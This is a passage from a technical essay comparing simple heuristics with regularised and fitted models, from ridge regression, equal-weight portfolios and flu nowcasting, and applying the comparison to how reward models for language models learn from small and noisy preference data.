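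### Ridge regression and the middle ground

Choosing between regression and tallying is unnecessary if a method can lie between them. A developer can likewise combine a string-overlap score such as BLEU with a reward model. In statistics, the standard example is *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − prediction)² + θ × Σw²

The first term measures how badly the model fits the training cases, and the second penalises large weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and depend less on chance variation in the sample. Bayesian reasoning gives the same weights if it starts with the *prior* (an assumption made before seeing the data) that each weight is probably close to zero. A larger θ means a stronger prior.

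Ridge regression shrinks the weight on every cue but discards none. The *lasso*, a related method that penalises the absolute size of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero. *Can machines learn weak signals* compares the two when each cue carries only a little information. Ridge regression predicts better there than always forecasting zero, but the lasso does not.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of such regularised models. The proof for tallying assumes that the direction of every cue is known. If the cues are coded so that all their weights are positive, the prior for each weight is the positive half of a normal curve with spread η, and its mean is about 0.80η. When η is tiny, the sample barely changes the estimates, so every weight stays at about 0.80η. Only the ratios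 of the weights matter in choosing between two options, so a model with these equal weights makes the same choices as tallying.

The model for take-the-best learns the cue directions from data. It predicts the outcome once for each cue, and in each prediction it penalises the weights of all the other cues. Without a penalty, every prediction matches ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each prediction uses only its own cue, with a weight that depends only on that cue's validity. Following the strongest of these predictions is then equivalent to take-the-best, and following the majority is equivalent to tallying.

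Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, which have between 3 and 18 cues. They trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs of objects, tested on the remaining pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times for each size. (Two data sets were too small for 115 pairs.)

| Comparison | Data sets | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying beat ordinary regression | 11 of 20 | 10 and 20 |
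| Take-the-best beat ordinary regression | 18 of 20 | 10 and 20 |
| An intermediate penalty beat both tallying and regression, directions known | 20 of 20 | all sizes |

Intermediate penalties were also best in all 20 data sets when the model learned the directions and used the tallying rule, and they were usually best with the take-the-best rule. When the directions were known in advance, regression restricted to those directions beat tallying, so much of tallying's advantage in the earlier comparisons came from regression getting directions wrong in small samples.

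Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best policy, and that heuristics succeed because they imply strong priors that roughly fit many real environments. Their conclusion challenges the explanation of less-is-more effects but not the effects themselves, since take-the-best did beat regression in most of the data sets.

The researchers compared the accuracy of about 20 penalty strengths on the test pairs. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate strength, but someone with only the training pairs would still have had to find that strength. The researchers acknowledge that the best strength may vary between domains.

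### From a penalty on unequal weights to tallying

Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, offer a more direct route from regression to tallying. Their method, STEW (short for "shrinkage toward equal weights"), penalises differences between weights instead of their size. It minimises

Σ(y − prediction)² + λ × Σ(wᵢ − wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of cues. Equal weights incur no penalty, however large they are. As λ grows, any difference between two weights costs more than the better fit it brings. In the limit, the method estimates a single common weight, which is tallying if every cue points in the right direction.

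The steps in between are easy to calculate when the cues are standardised and exactly uncorrelated in the training sample. Let b be the weight that ordinary regression gives to a cue, and b̄ the average of these weights. With n cases and k cues, the STEW weight is

w = b̄ + s × (b − b̄), where s = n / (n + kλ)

The factor s is the share of the estimated differences that the method keeps. It is 1 for regression and approaches 0 for equal weights. The next table applies this to the five-cue example, with the best possible penalty for ridge regression and for STEW. The errors of regression and equal weights are slightly lower than before because uncorrelated cues are easier to tell apart.

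| Training cases | Regression | Ridge, best θ | Equal weights | STEW, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.101 | 0.005 |

With 20 cases, the best STEW model keeps a third of the estimated differences between weights and beats both equal weights and unpenalized regression. Equal weights beat even the best ridge model at this size, because the average weight is a better first guess than zero. With 1,000 cases, neither penalty makes much difference.

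The best λ is 8 in every row. It depends on the noise and how much the true weights differ, not on the sample size. Doubling the noise variance raises the best λ to 16, and moving the true weights twice as far apart lowers it to 2. Both the noise and the differences between the true weights can change when the distribution does.

The best reply from defenders of simple rules is that the right penalty is hard to set. The usual method is *cross-validation*, which fits the model with several penalties on one part of the data, checks each on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts best. AIhub's *How to regularize your regression* (2024) describes finding a more principled method as a problem that has been open for decades. Cross-validation also needs labelled cases from the distribution where the evaluator will be used. Someone moving to a new domain has none, and a penalty tuned on the old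 domain may be wrong for the new one.

Scarce data make learned weights less reliable even without a shift. Over 13 real data sets, Lichtenberg and Şimşek found that equal weights predicted best with very small training sets and STEW with small to medium ones. With large ones, all the regularised methods did equally well. Equal weights are a limiting case of STEW, so STEW would never have lost to them with a perfectly chosen λ. It lost because λ was chosen from too few cases. However, they took the cue directions in this comparison from a model fitted to each whole data set, including the test cases, which helped equal weights. When they estimated the directions from the training cases alone, STEW did no better on average than a standard combination of ridge and lasso.

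A partial solution is to choose a prior that does little harm when the penalty is too strong. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022) modified ridge regression to shrink the weights toward those of a heuristic instead of toward zero, so that the penalty becomes θ × Σ(w − w_prior)². They trained on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 data sets. With a very strong penalty, ordinary ridge regression fell to chance, while the new versions fell only to the accuracy of tallying or take-the-best.

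Someone still has to pick the heuristic, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that a small sample may not reveal which one is best. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) found the same difficulty on 60 data sets. At least one simple model predicted well in nearly every data set, but no single model did so in all of them.

Pretraining fits this formula too. If fine-tuning keeps a network close to its pretrained weights, those weights act as w_prior. A reward model and a tallying rule then both rely on prior assumptions, and the question is which assumptions still hold on new input.

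### Down-weighting rules inside a reward model

*ENCORE* applies graded trust to a learned reward. Li and colleagues selected ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a large language model rate each response in their 70,000 pairs on every rule. They trained a smaller reward model to predict the ten ratings. The model's final score is a weighted sum of the predicted ratings, so the question of how to weight them arises here, as it does in tallying.

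The method sets the weights by *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the possible values. If a share p of responses receives each rating, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p. A rule with entropy H then gets a weight proportional to

e^(−H/τ)

where τ, called the temperature, is 2 by default. Suppose one rule uses five possible ratings equally often, and another gives 90% of responses the top rating and spreads the rest evenly. Their entropies are 1.61 and 0.46, so the second rule counts 1.8 times as much. At a very high temperature, all rules count equally, as in tallying. At a temperature of 0.2, the second rule would count about 300 times as much, which amounts to ignoring the first.

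Li and colleagues chose this formula because high-entropy rules agreed less often with human preferences. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one data set and −0.96 on the other. This pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight, even though it cannot distinguish between responses.

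| Weighting of the ten rules | Accuracy, Skywork start | Accuracy, FsfairX start |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Weights from a trained network | 86.0% | not given |
| Entropy weights | 88.5% | 83.1% |

The two columns start from different reward models. Entropy weighting was best in both. In the first column, it raised accuracy over equal weights from 79.4% to 91.9% on one of the five tests and by at most 2 points on the other four. Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy did worse than weighting all ten, which suggests that it is better to reduce a doubtful rule's influence than to discard the rule.

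The trained network, which learned from data how to combine the rules, gained only half a point over equal weights. The entropy formula gained more without using any preference labels. A developer could recalculate the entropies on unlabelled responses from a new domain, which would partly answer the objection that the right penalty is unknown there. But this would help only if low entropy still correlated with accuracy in that domain, and checking that requires labels.

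The choice between a simple rule, a learned evaluator and a blend of the two depends on several empirical questions. Comparisons of heuristics with regression drew their test and training cases from the same source, so does the variance argument still hold when the distribution shifts? Do reward models learn from noisy preferences what makes a response good, or do they mainly learn cues such as length and refusal? How accurately do they score unfamiliar input, and are simple rules any more accurate there? Which kind of score remains useful once developers optimise a policy against it?

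## From new samples to new distributions: what the variance argument does not show

The comparisons of heuristics and regression on the 20 data sets used training and test cases from the same source. They measure how well a method performs with a small sample, but give no direct evidence about its performance on cases from a different source.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, use *out-of-population* for tests on out-of-distribution cases, such as those from a later year or another region. These cases can include events with no counterpart in the training data.

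The case for simple rules extends to such tests only with an extra premise, that the relation a simple rule relies on is more stable than the relations a fitted model learns. Equal weights rely mainly on the direction of each cue. The five-cue example shows what happens when the premise holds. With 46 training cases, regression and equal weights tie at an excess error of 0.125. Suppose the true weights then reverse order, from 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The excess error of regression rises to 0.525, because it learned the old weights. Equal weights stay at 0.125, because the direction of each cue and the average weight have not changed.

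Whether a cue's direction is stable is an empirical question, and the answer varies by subject. Good school grades will probably keep predicting good university grades, even if the relation gets stronger or weaker. But the data on speed limits and accidents showed that the direction people expect can be wrong in a particular setting, and someone who assumes that a cue keeps its direction in a new setting can make the same mistake.

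### The same shift can favour either method

A covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the true weights fixed. Suppose the variance of one cue rises from 1 to 9 in deployment. Any error in that cue's weight then adds nine times as much to the squared error as before.

With 46 training cases, each weight that regression estimates has a variance of 1/40. The variances of the five cues now add up to 13, so its excess error is 13/40 = 0.325, whichever cue has changed. The equal-weights method estimates a single multiplier, with a variance of 0.005, which contributes 13 × 0.005 = 0.065. Its squared bias depends on the cue. If the cue's true weight is w, the excess error is

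0.10 + 8 × (0.3 − w)² + 0.065

The next table also includes a concept shift, in which the inputs keep their original variance but one cue's weight changes sign, for example from 0.5 to −0.5.

| True weight of the changed cue | Wider spread: regression | Wider spread: equal weights | Reversal: regression | Reversal: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.325** | 0.485 | 1.125 | **0.725** |
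| 0.4 | 0.325 | **0.245** | 0.765 | **0.605** |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | **0.165** | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | **0.245** | **0.285** | 0.365 |
| 0.1 | **0.325** | 0.485 | **0.165** | 0.245 |

When the spread of a cue grows, equal weights do better if the cue's true weight is close to the average and worse if it is far from the average. The size of the shift is the same in every row, so knowing how much the inputs have changed isn't enough to pick the better method.

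When a cue reverses, error grows less for the method that gave that cue less weight. Equal weights therefore do better than regression if a strong cue reverses, but worse if a weak one does. When the strongest cue reverses, both methods have an excess error above 0.55, the excess error from ignoring all five cues and predicting the average outcome.

Of these shifts, more training data helps only with covariate shift, the wider spread. With 1,006 cases, regression's excess error under that shift falls to 0.013, while that of equal weights remains at 0.423 if the changed cue is the strongest. If the strongest cue reverses, regression still has an excess error of about 1, however many old cases it has learned from. The improvement under covariate shift also depends on the outcome being a weighted sum of the cues, as it is in this example. Reward models rarely have exactly the right form, and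 Ackermann and colleagues showed that when the form is wrong, extra data from the old distribution need not close the gap.

### When users stop wanting long answers

Always picking the longer answer matched users' choices in 65.1% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. If every user's taste in length reversed and the answers stayed the same, this rule would match 34.9% of their choices, which is worse than chance. The rule could not adapt to the change because it measures only length.

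A fitted model may or may not do better than the length rule. Suppose more users begin to write "answer in one sentence". For a reward model that takes the prompt as input, this is a covariate shift, because the right answer to any given prompt stays the same. The model can handle it if its training pairs included similar requests in which the short answer was preferred. For the length rule, which does not use the prompt, it amounts to a concept shift, because length has changed from a good sign to a bad one.

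If the training pairs contained no requests for brevity, the reward model may have learned only that longer answers tend to win. In that case it will fail on such requests, as will the rule of preferring the longer answer. What real reward models learn about length depends on their preference data.

Neither can handle a change like the one in the medical policy described earlier if nothing in the prompt mentions it. An evaluator with fixed weights will keep giving the old verdicts. Someone has to supply new labels, rewrite the grading instructions or replace the rule.

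### Equal shares in a changing market

Financial markets provide a test with real change over time. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a comparison of 15 investment methods from *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009). *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft, describes the procedure in detail. For each month, the researchers estimated average returns, risks and correlations from the previous 120 months, used the estimates to choose how much to put into each asset, and recorded the return in the following month. The equal split always put 1/N of the money into each of N assets.

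Harry Markowitz's classic method (1952) optimises the balance between average return and risk. The table shows its Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation) in three of the seven data sets. The "hindsight" column uses weights calculated from the whole period, including the months under test.

| Data set | Markowitz, hindsight | Markowitz, following month | Equal split |
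|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

With perfect estimates, optimising would have done far better than splitting the money equally, but the estimates were so poor that it did worse. An example from the draft shows why. Two assets have the same average return of 8%, the same risk, and a correlation of 0.99 between their returns. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's average return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means selling borrowed shares of it. In the international data, the proportion assigned to the US index ranged from −105,096% to +32,176%.

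The other methods included several designed to limit such errors, but those that beat the equal split did so only in some data sets. Optimising also did relatively well in the data set with only three assets, where there was less to estimate.

This looks like evidence that a simple rule copes better with a changing world, but the researchers' explanation does not involve change. They calculated how many months of data the Markowitz method would need to beat the equal split if returns always came from the same normal distribution. In the simplest case, where the investor knows the risks and correlations and estimates only the average returns, the equal split is expected to do better if

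N / M > S² − E²

N is the number of assets and M is the number of months in the window. S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, and E is that of the equal split. With invented monthly values of 0.15 for S and 0.12 for E, the right-hand side is 0.0081, so 25 assets would require a window of about 3,100 months. The researchers' estimate for the US stock market, which also allowed for errors in estimating the risks, was about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

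The equal split would therefore win with 120 months of data even if the market never changed. DeMiguel and colleagues got similar results with a window that kept all the old data. The study is strong evidence for the small-sample argument, but it can't separate the effect of small samples from that of shift.

Stock market data from after the start of the Covid pandemic provide a more direct test. The economist Haley compared an equal split with a portfolio that maximised the Sharpe ratio, using 1,100 resampled data sets of S&P 500 stocks from 2007 to 2021. The main comparison divided training from test data at April 2020. On the test data, the equal split had significantly better Sharpe ratios in ten of eleven sectors, but the optimised portfolio did significantly better in all eleven on shortfall, a measure of large losses. Which method did better after the shift therefore depended on the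 measure used.

### Objections to the portfolio result

The main objection is to how the optimising methods got their estimates. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, summarises the criticism by Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) that no sensible investor would treat a short run of past returns as a forecast. In February 2009, US stocks had returned −5.66% over the previous 60 months and bonds about 3%, so an investor who expected this to continue would have had no reason to hold stocks. Kritzman and his co-authors found that optimised portfolios beat the equal split when they used longer histories, or even rough but plausible guesses about returns.

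If they are right, the fitted method failed because it lacked a good prior, and adding one was better than giving up on optimisation. This agrees with the evidence from ridge regression that the best method often lies between a simple rule and an unrestricted fit. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) discusses another way to reduce estimation, which is to hold fewer assets. More assets bring more opportunities in theory but also require more estimates, so a smaller portfolio can do better on new data.

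Researchers have since proposed many methods for beating the equal split, but it is hard to know how many would work on new data. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, by Yuan and Zhou, lists several of them. Collins reports that Hsu and colleagues (2018) attributed most of the reported gains to *data snooping*, which means trying many methods or data sets and publishing the successes. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 methods that earlier papers had reported as better than the equal split. Because results from a few data sets can be unrepresentative, Li measured performance on many data sets as well as on a standard one. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original study with newer data in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and again found no method that consistently beat the equal split.

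The equal split has therefore held up well as a benchmark, the only use DeMiguel and colleagues recommended it for. Applying it also requires a choice that the comparisons leave out. Collins points out that someone with two bonds and three stocks could divide their money equally among the five assets or between the two classes, and the rule doesn't specify which.

### Last week's flu figure against Google Flu Trends

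Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures about a week late. Google's engineers picked 45 of 50 million search queries and fitted a model to data from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 to 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

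In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual winter season. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Google revised it twice more and closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends' published estimates with a *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share will equal the most recent official figure, for every week from March 2007 to August 2015. The heuristic missed the true share by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The heuristic was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US regions.

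Katsikopoulos and colleagues give two reasons that involve distribution shift. The model had learned that flu comes in winter, but swine flu did not. People also searched for flu out of curiosity when it was in the news, so the same number of searches no longer indicated the same amount of illness. Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, may have had a similar effect. So, as the extra premise requires, the relation between searches and illness was less stable than the relation between one week's flu and the next.

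### Simplicity or fresh data?

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues instead that the heuristic won because it adapts quickly, and that complex models can adapt too. Suppose that weekly values scatter independently around a mean with variance σ², and that the mean then moves by an amount d. A model that keeps predicting the old mean has an expected squared error of d² + σ² every week. The recency heuristic's prediction is centred on the old mean only in the first week after the move. From the second week on, its expected squared error is 2σ², because it copies last week's noise into its prediction and so doubles the error variance.

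The heuristic is thus better in the long run if d is larger than σ. With d = 2σ, the error is 5σ² for the fixed model and 2σ² for the heuristic. With d = 0.5σ, the error is 1.25σ² for the fixed model and still 2σ² for the heuristic, so the fixed model is better even though its mean is out of date.

Several methods help separate simplicity from adaptability. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) built ARGO, a model that combines past CDC figures with up to 100 search terms. It refits its weights every week to the previous two years of data and drops terms that add little, keeping 14 on average. The table compares it with the methods that Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested. ARGO's figure covers a slightly shorter period, March 2009 to July 2015, but the recency heuristic's error was also 0.20 in that period.

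| Method | Fitted weights | Use of official figures | Mean error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure from a year earlier | None | A year old | 0.73 |
| Google Flu Trends | Many, revised three times | Mostly from before the last revision | 0.38 |
| Most recent figure | None | Every week | 0.20 |
| Regression on the most recent figure | Two, refitted weekly | Every week | about 0.20 |
| ARGO | Many, refitted weekly | Every week | 0.13 |

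The rule in the first row is as simple as the recency heuristic, but its error is almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. ARGO, the most accurate method, is also one of the most complex. It had a lower average error than the recency heuristic in the swine flu outbreak and in all five regular flu seasons that Yang and colleagues report. In the 2012–13 season, Google Flu Trends had five times the heuristic's error, while ARGO had two thirds of it. Access to recent official figures explains much more of the ranking than simplicity does.

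Other studies also found that the search data were useful if the model kept learning. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, a model that constantly updated its weights had 16.0% to 52.7% less error when it used Google Flu Trends along with past flu levels than when it used past levels alone. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected Google's estimates with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that learned from the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 89% in the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong, and by 44% over the other four seasons.

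Kandula and Shaman also found a flaw in most earlier tests of Google Flu Trends. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after their first release, and the tests used the revised figures, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their analysis with the preliminary figures where they were available. The average error rose to 0.27 for the heuristic, 0.42 for Google Flu Trends, and 0.24 for the two-parameter regression. The heuristic still clearly beat Google's model, but the regression now did slightly better than the heuristic. The heuristic still had the lowest median relative error of the three.

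Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, object that the study included no strong machine-learning or epidemiological competitor and did not estimate uncertainty. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested rules that add a share of the latest weekly change to the latest figure. The average error ranged from 0.172 to 0.198 depending on the share, so even the best share improved on the plain heuristic by only about 13%. They accept that complex models do better in some areas and want research to map those areas.

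The heuristic also fails in predictable ways. Castle notes that it cannot forecast an epidemic during exponential growth. If cases double every week, its prediction is always half the true number.

The recency heuristic worked because each week it received the correct answer to a nearly identical question. Most simple rules for judging AI responses lack this advantage. The equivalent for an evaluator would be a steady supply of human verdicts on current models' responses, but a rule such as "prefer the longer answer" would not use them. A developer who has such verdicts can also use them to refit a reward model, as ARGO's designers did with their flu model.

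## What reward models learn from small and noisy preference data

Refitting a reward model on new human verdicts helps only if the model learns from them what makes a response good. A model that mostly measures length is in effect a simple heuristic, but it can still be fairly accurate on pairs like those it was trained on. Overall accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to look at which pairs a model gets right.

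### Counterfactual memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference data set. For any given pair of responses, 20 of the runs included it in training and five did not. They then calculated

Counterfactual memorisation = P(seen) − P(held out)

where P is the average probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice. Take two pairs with a P(seen) of 0.95. If P(held out) is 0.90, the difference is 0.05, and the model has learned something general that also covers this pair. If P(held out) is 0.30, the difference is 0.65, and the model gets the pair right only because it has seen the answer.

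The experiment used two preference data sets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers from 21 chatbots, yielding 57,900 pairs of answers. In the English part of Community, users chose the best of four answers from a single model, yielding 137,000 pairs. The reward model was a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community. Stopping after one pass through the data would have given 65% and 72%, but the researchers made three passes to study memorisation. Developers would normally stop earlier, so reward models in use have probably memorised less than this one.

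### Easy pairs, familiar chatbots and long answers

To find out what the models had memorised, the researchers trained a second, small network to predict P(seen), P(held out) and the difference between them. Its inputs were the 84 features described earlier, plus information about the users and chatbots. The table shows how much each group of inputs influenced the predictions, measured by the average size of its contribution.

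| Feature group | PRISM, seen | PRISM, held out | Community, seen | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which chatbot wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | one model only | one model only |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

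The models became very confident about training pairs in which the user had a strong preference, but did not get much better at recognising strong preferences in held-out pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because widening a correct lead from three points to five cuts the loss on that pair from about 0.05 to 0.007 without changing any ranking. Memorising would be more useful for close or unusual pairs, which general rules get wrong.

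The PRISM figures are hard to interpret on this point because the training loss for that data set included the strength of preference. The pattern was similar for Community, where the loss did not include it. However, the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference in Community from prompts that several users had received.

The most influential feature on PRISM was which chatbot wrote each answer. The reward models' inputs did not include this information, so the models must have inferred it from the chatbots' styles. Their ranking of the 21 chatbots closely matched the users' own, so style helps predict preferences within PRISM but not for a chatbot released later. When a user preferred an answer from a usually unpopular chatbot, the models were moderately less accurate on training pairs and much less accurate on unseen pairs.

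In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment. The models had apparently learned something about how the data set was put together.

Length, complexity and compliance had about twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on seen ones, the opposite of the pattern for strength of preference. On held-out pairs, the models tended to favour the longer, more complex and more compliant answer. When the user had preferred the other answer, the models got the pair right mainly by memorising it. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the user preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word.

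A smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave very similar results. The larger model memorised slightly more and was not much better on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues do not claim that the findings hold above ten billion parameters.

### A heuristic that nobody chose

These results suggest that out of distribution, a reward model may be left with only length and compliance to judge by, since memorised pairs don't help with new questions and familiar styles don't help with new chatbots. It could then act as a crude heuristic that nobody chose. A developer who deliberately prefers longer answers knows when that rule will fail, but the developer of a reward model may not even know which rule it relies on. The rule also varies with the training data. For example, the safety-trained model in *ENCORE* favoured refusals, while the models here favoured compliance.

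This is an inference, because the held-out pairs came from the same two data sets as the training pairs. The results are also only associations, because the researchers did not test how changing an answer's length affected its score.

The greater influence of length on held-out pairs doesn't prove that the reward model gives length too much weight. Length is a valid cue in many data sets, and a model that used it well would also rely on it more for held-out pairs, because it could have memorized the verdicts on training pairs but would need cues to predict the rest.

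In a more direct test, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WorldPM*) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with users' votes as labels. The models' choices correlated more strongly with answer length than the votes did, which the researchers took as a sign that the models relied too much on length. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because if voters prefer the longer answer 65% of the time and length is the only usable cue, a model predicts their votes best by always picking the longer answer.

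The change during training is better evidence that the models relied on length more than the task required early on. As they grew and saw more data, their accuracy rose and the correlation with length tended to fall. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won and on 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had won. A rule that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so the model had already learned a good deal besides length. Its accuracy then stayed roughly stable on the first group of pairs and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data on the second.

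Memorisation isn't always harmful. Some preferences are exceptions that no general rule covers, and Verhoeven and colleagues cite research in which memorising such cases helps a model generalise, or is even necessary for learning. They criticise reward models for memorising the wrong pairs.

### How often annotators agree

Labels limit what any reward model can learn. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students judged the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses and agreed on nearly 80% of them. The paper cites agreement rates of 60% to 75% for comparison. People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

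A simple model shows what such figures imply. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

Agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Even a perfect evaluator would match a single annotator's labels only 1 − e of the time.

| Agreement between two annotators | Error rate of each | Measured accuracy of a perfect evaluator |
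|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% |
| 75% | 15% | 85% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |

Label errors also make differences between evaluators look smaller, because an error rate of e multiplies any lead by 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 20%, a true lead of 10 points over a simple rule shows up as 6 points. Noise in the training labels strengthens the case for simple rules, as it did in the five-cue example.

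Better procedures can reduce disagreement between annotators. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), improved instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. *HelpSteer2* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) report a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. It is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *HelpSteer2* raised kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706, partly by collecting up to five ratings and keeping the three that agreed best. That selection would raise kappa even if nobody had judged more carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reached 0.890 on 40,476 samples.

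Label quality varies widely across public preference data sets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels in the original HelpSteer are wrong, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, where random labels would be wrong about 50% of the time. These estimates may count some real differences in taste as errors. The paper also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so labels are least reliable on the pairs where general rules are least likely to help.

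AI annotators make labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could reflect a shared bias.

### More pairs or better pairs

Extra data brings slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a policy's true quality can improve when a developer optimises it against a reward model trained on M comparisons. They found that the gain is roughly proportional to

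√min(log M, K)

where K measures how far the policy may move from its starting point. The logarithm appears because the task resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the expected best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 25%.

The formula closely fitted the experiments, including those with noisy labels. But the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, so the noise was random and had none of the shared biases that human annotators may have.

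With real data, quality can matter more than quantity. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs from public sources did not improve a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen set. After people and language models had checked the data, a model with eight billion weights trained on about 290,000 pairs scored higher on average across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion weights.

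How people checked the preference pairs made a large difference. The starting model averaged 71.0 points. Its score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other tools as well.

Careful curation also appears to make reward models rely less on shortcuts such as style. In the hard condition of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse answer has the more appealing style. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly in 42.1% of these cases, worse than guessing, compared with 88.9% when style favoured the better answer. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on curated data scored 86.5% and 97.0%. Learned evaluators therefore need not depend so heavily on style, but the two models also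 differ in the amount of training data and the underlying network, so the improvement may not be due to curation alone.

Wang and colleagues tested models trained on data sets of three sizes on several kinds of task. The next table shows their results, adjusted for length and formatting, for a model with seven billion weights. The last column is for a model that first trained on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

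| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Correct mathematics | 71.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% | 71.6% |
| Correct code | 57.7% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 78.9% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Harmlessness | 72.7% | 69.7% | 62.9% | 74.0% |

With over 100 times as many pairs, accuracy rose by 8 points on mathematics and 3 points on users' choices, but fell by 10 points on harmlessness. These are three different data sets, so their contents also affect the differences. The last column supports the idea that earlier training provides a good prior. Starting from the Stack Exchange model improved every score in the table. On well-written but wrong answers, a model that started this way and trained on 7,000 pairs did better than one that trained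 on 800,000 pairs without that start.

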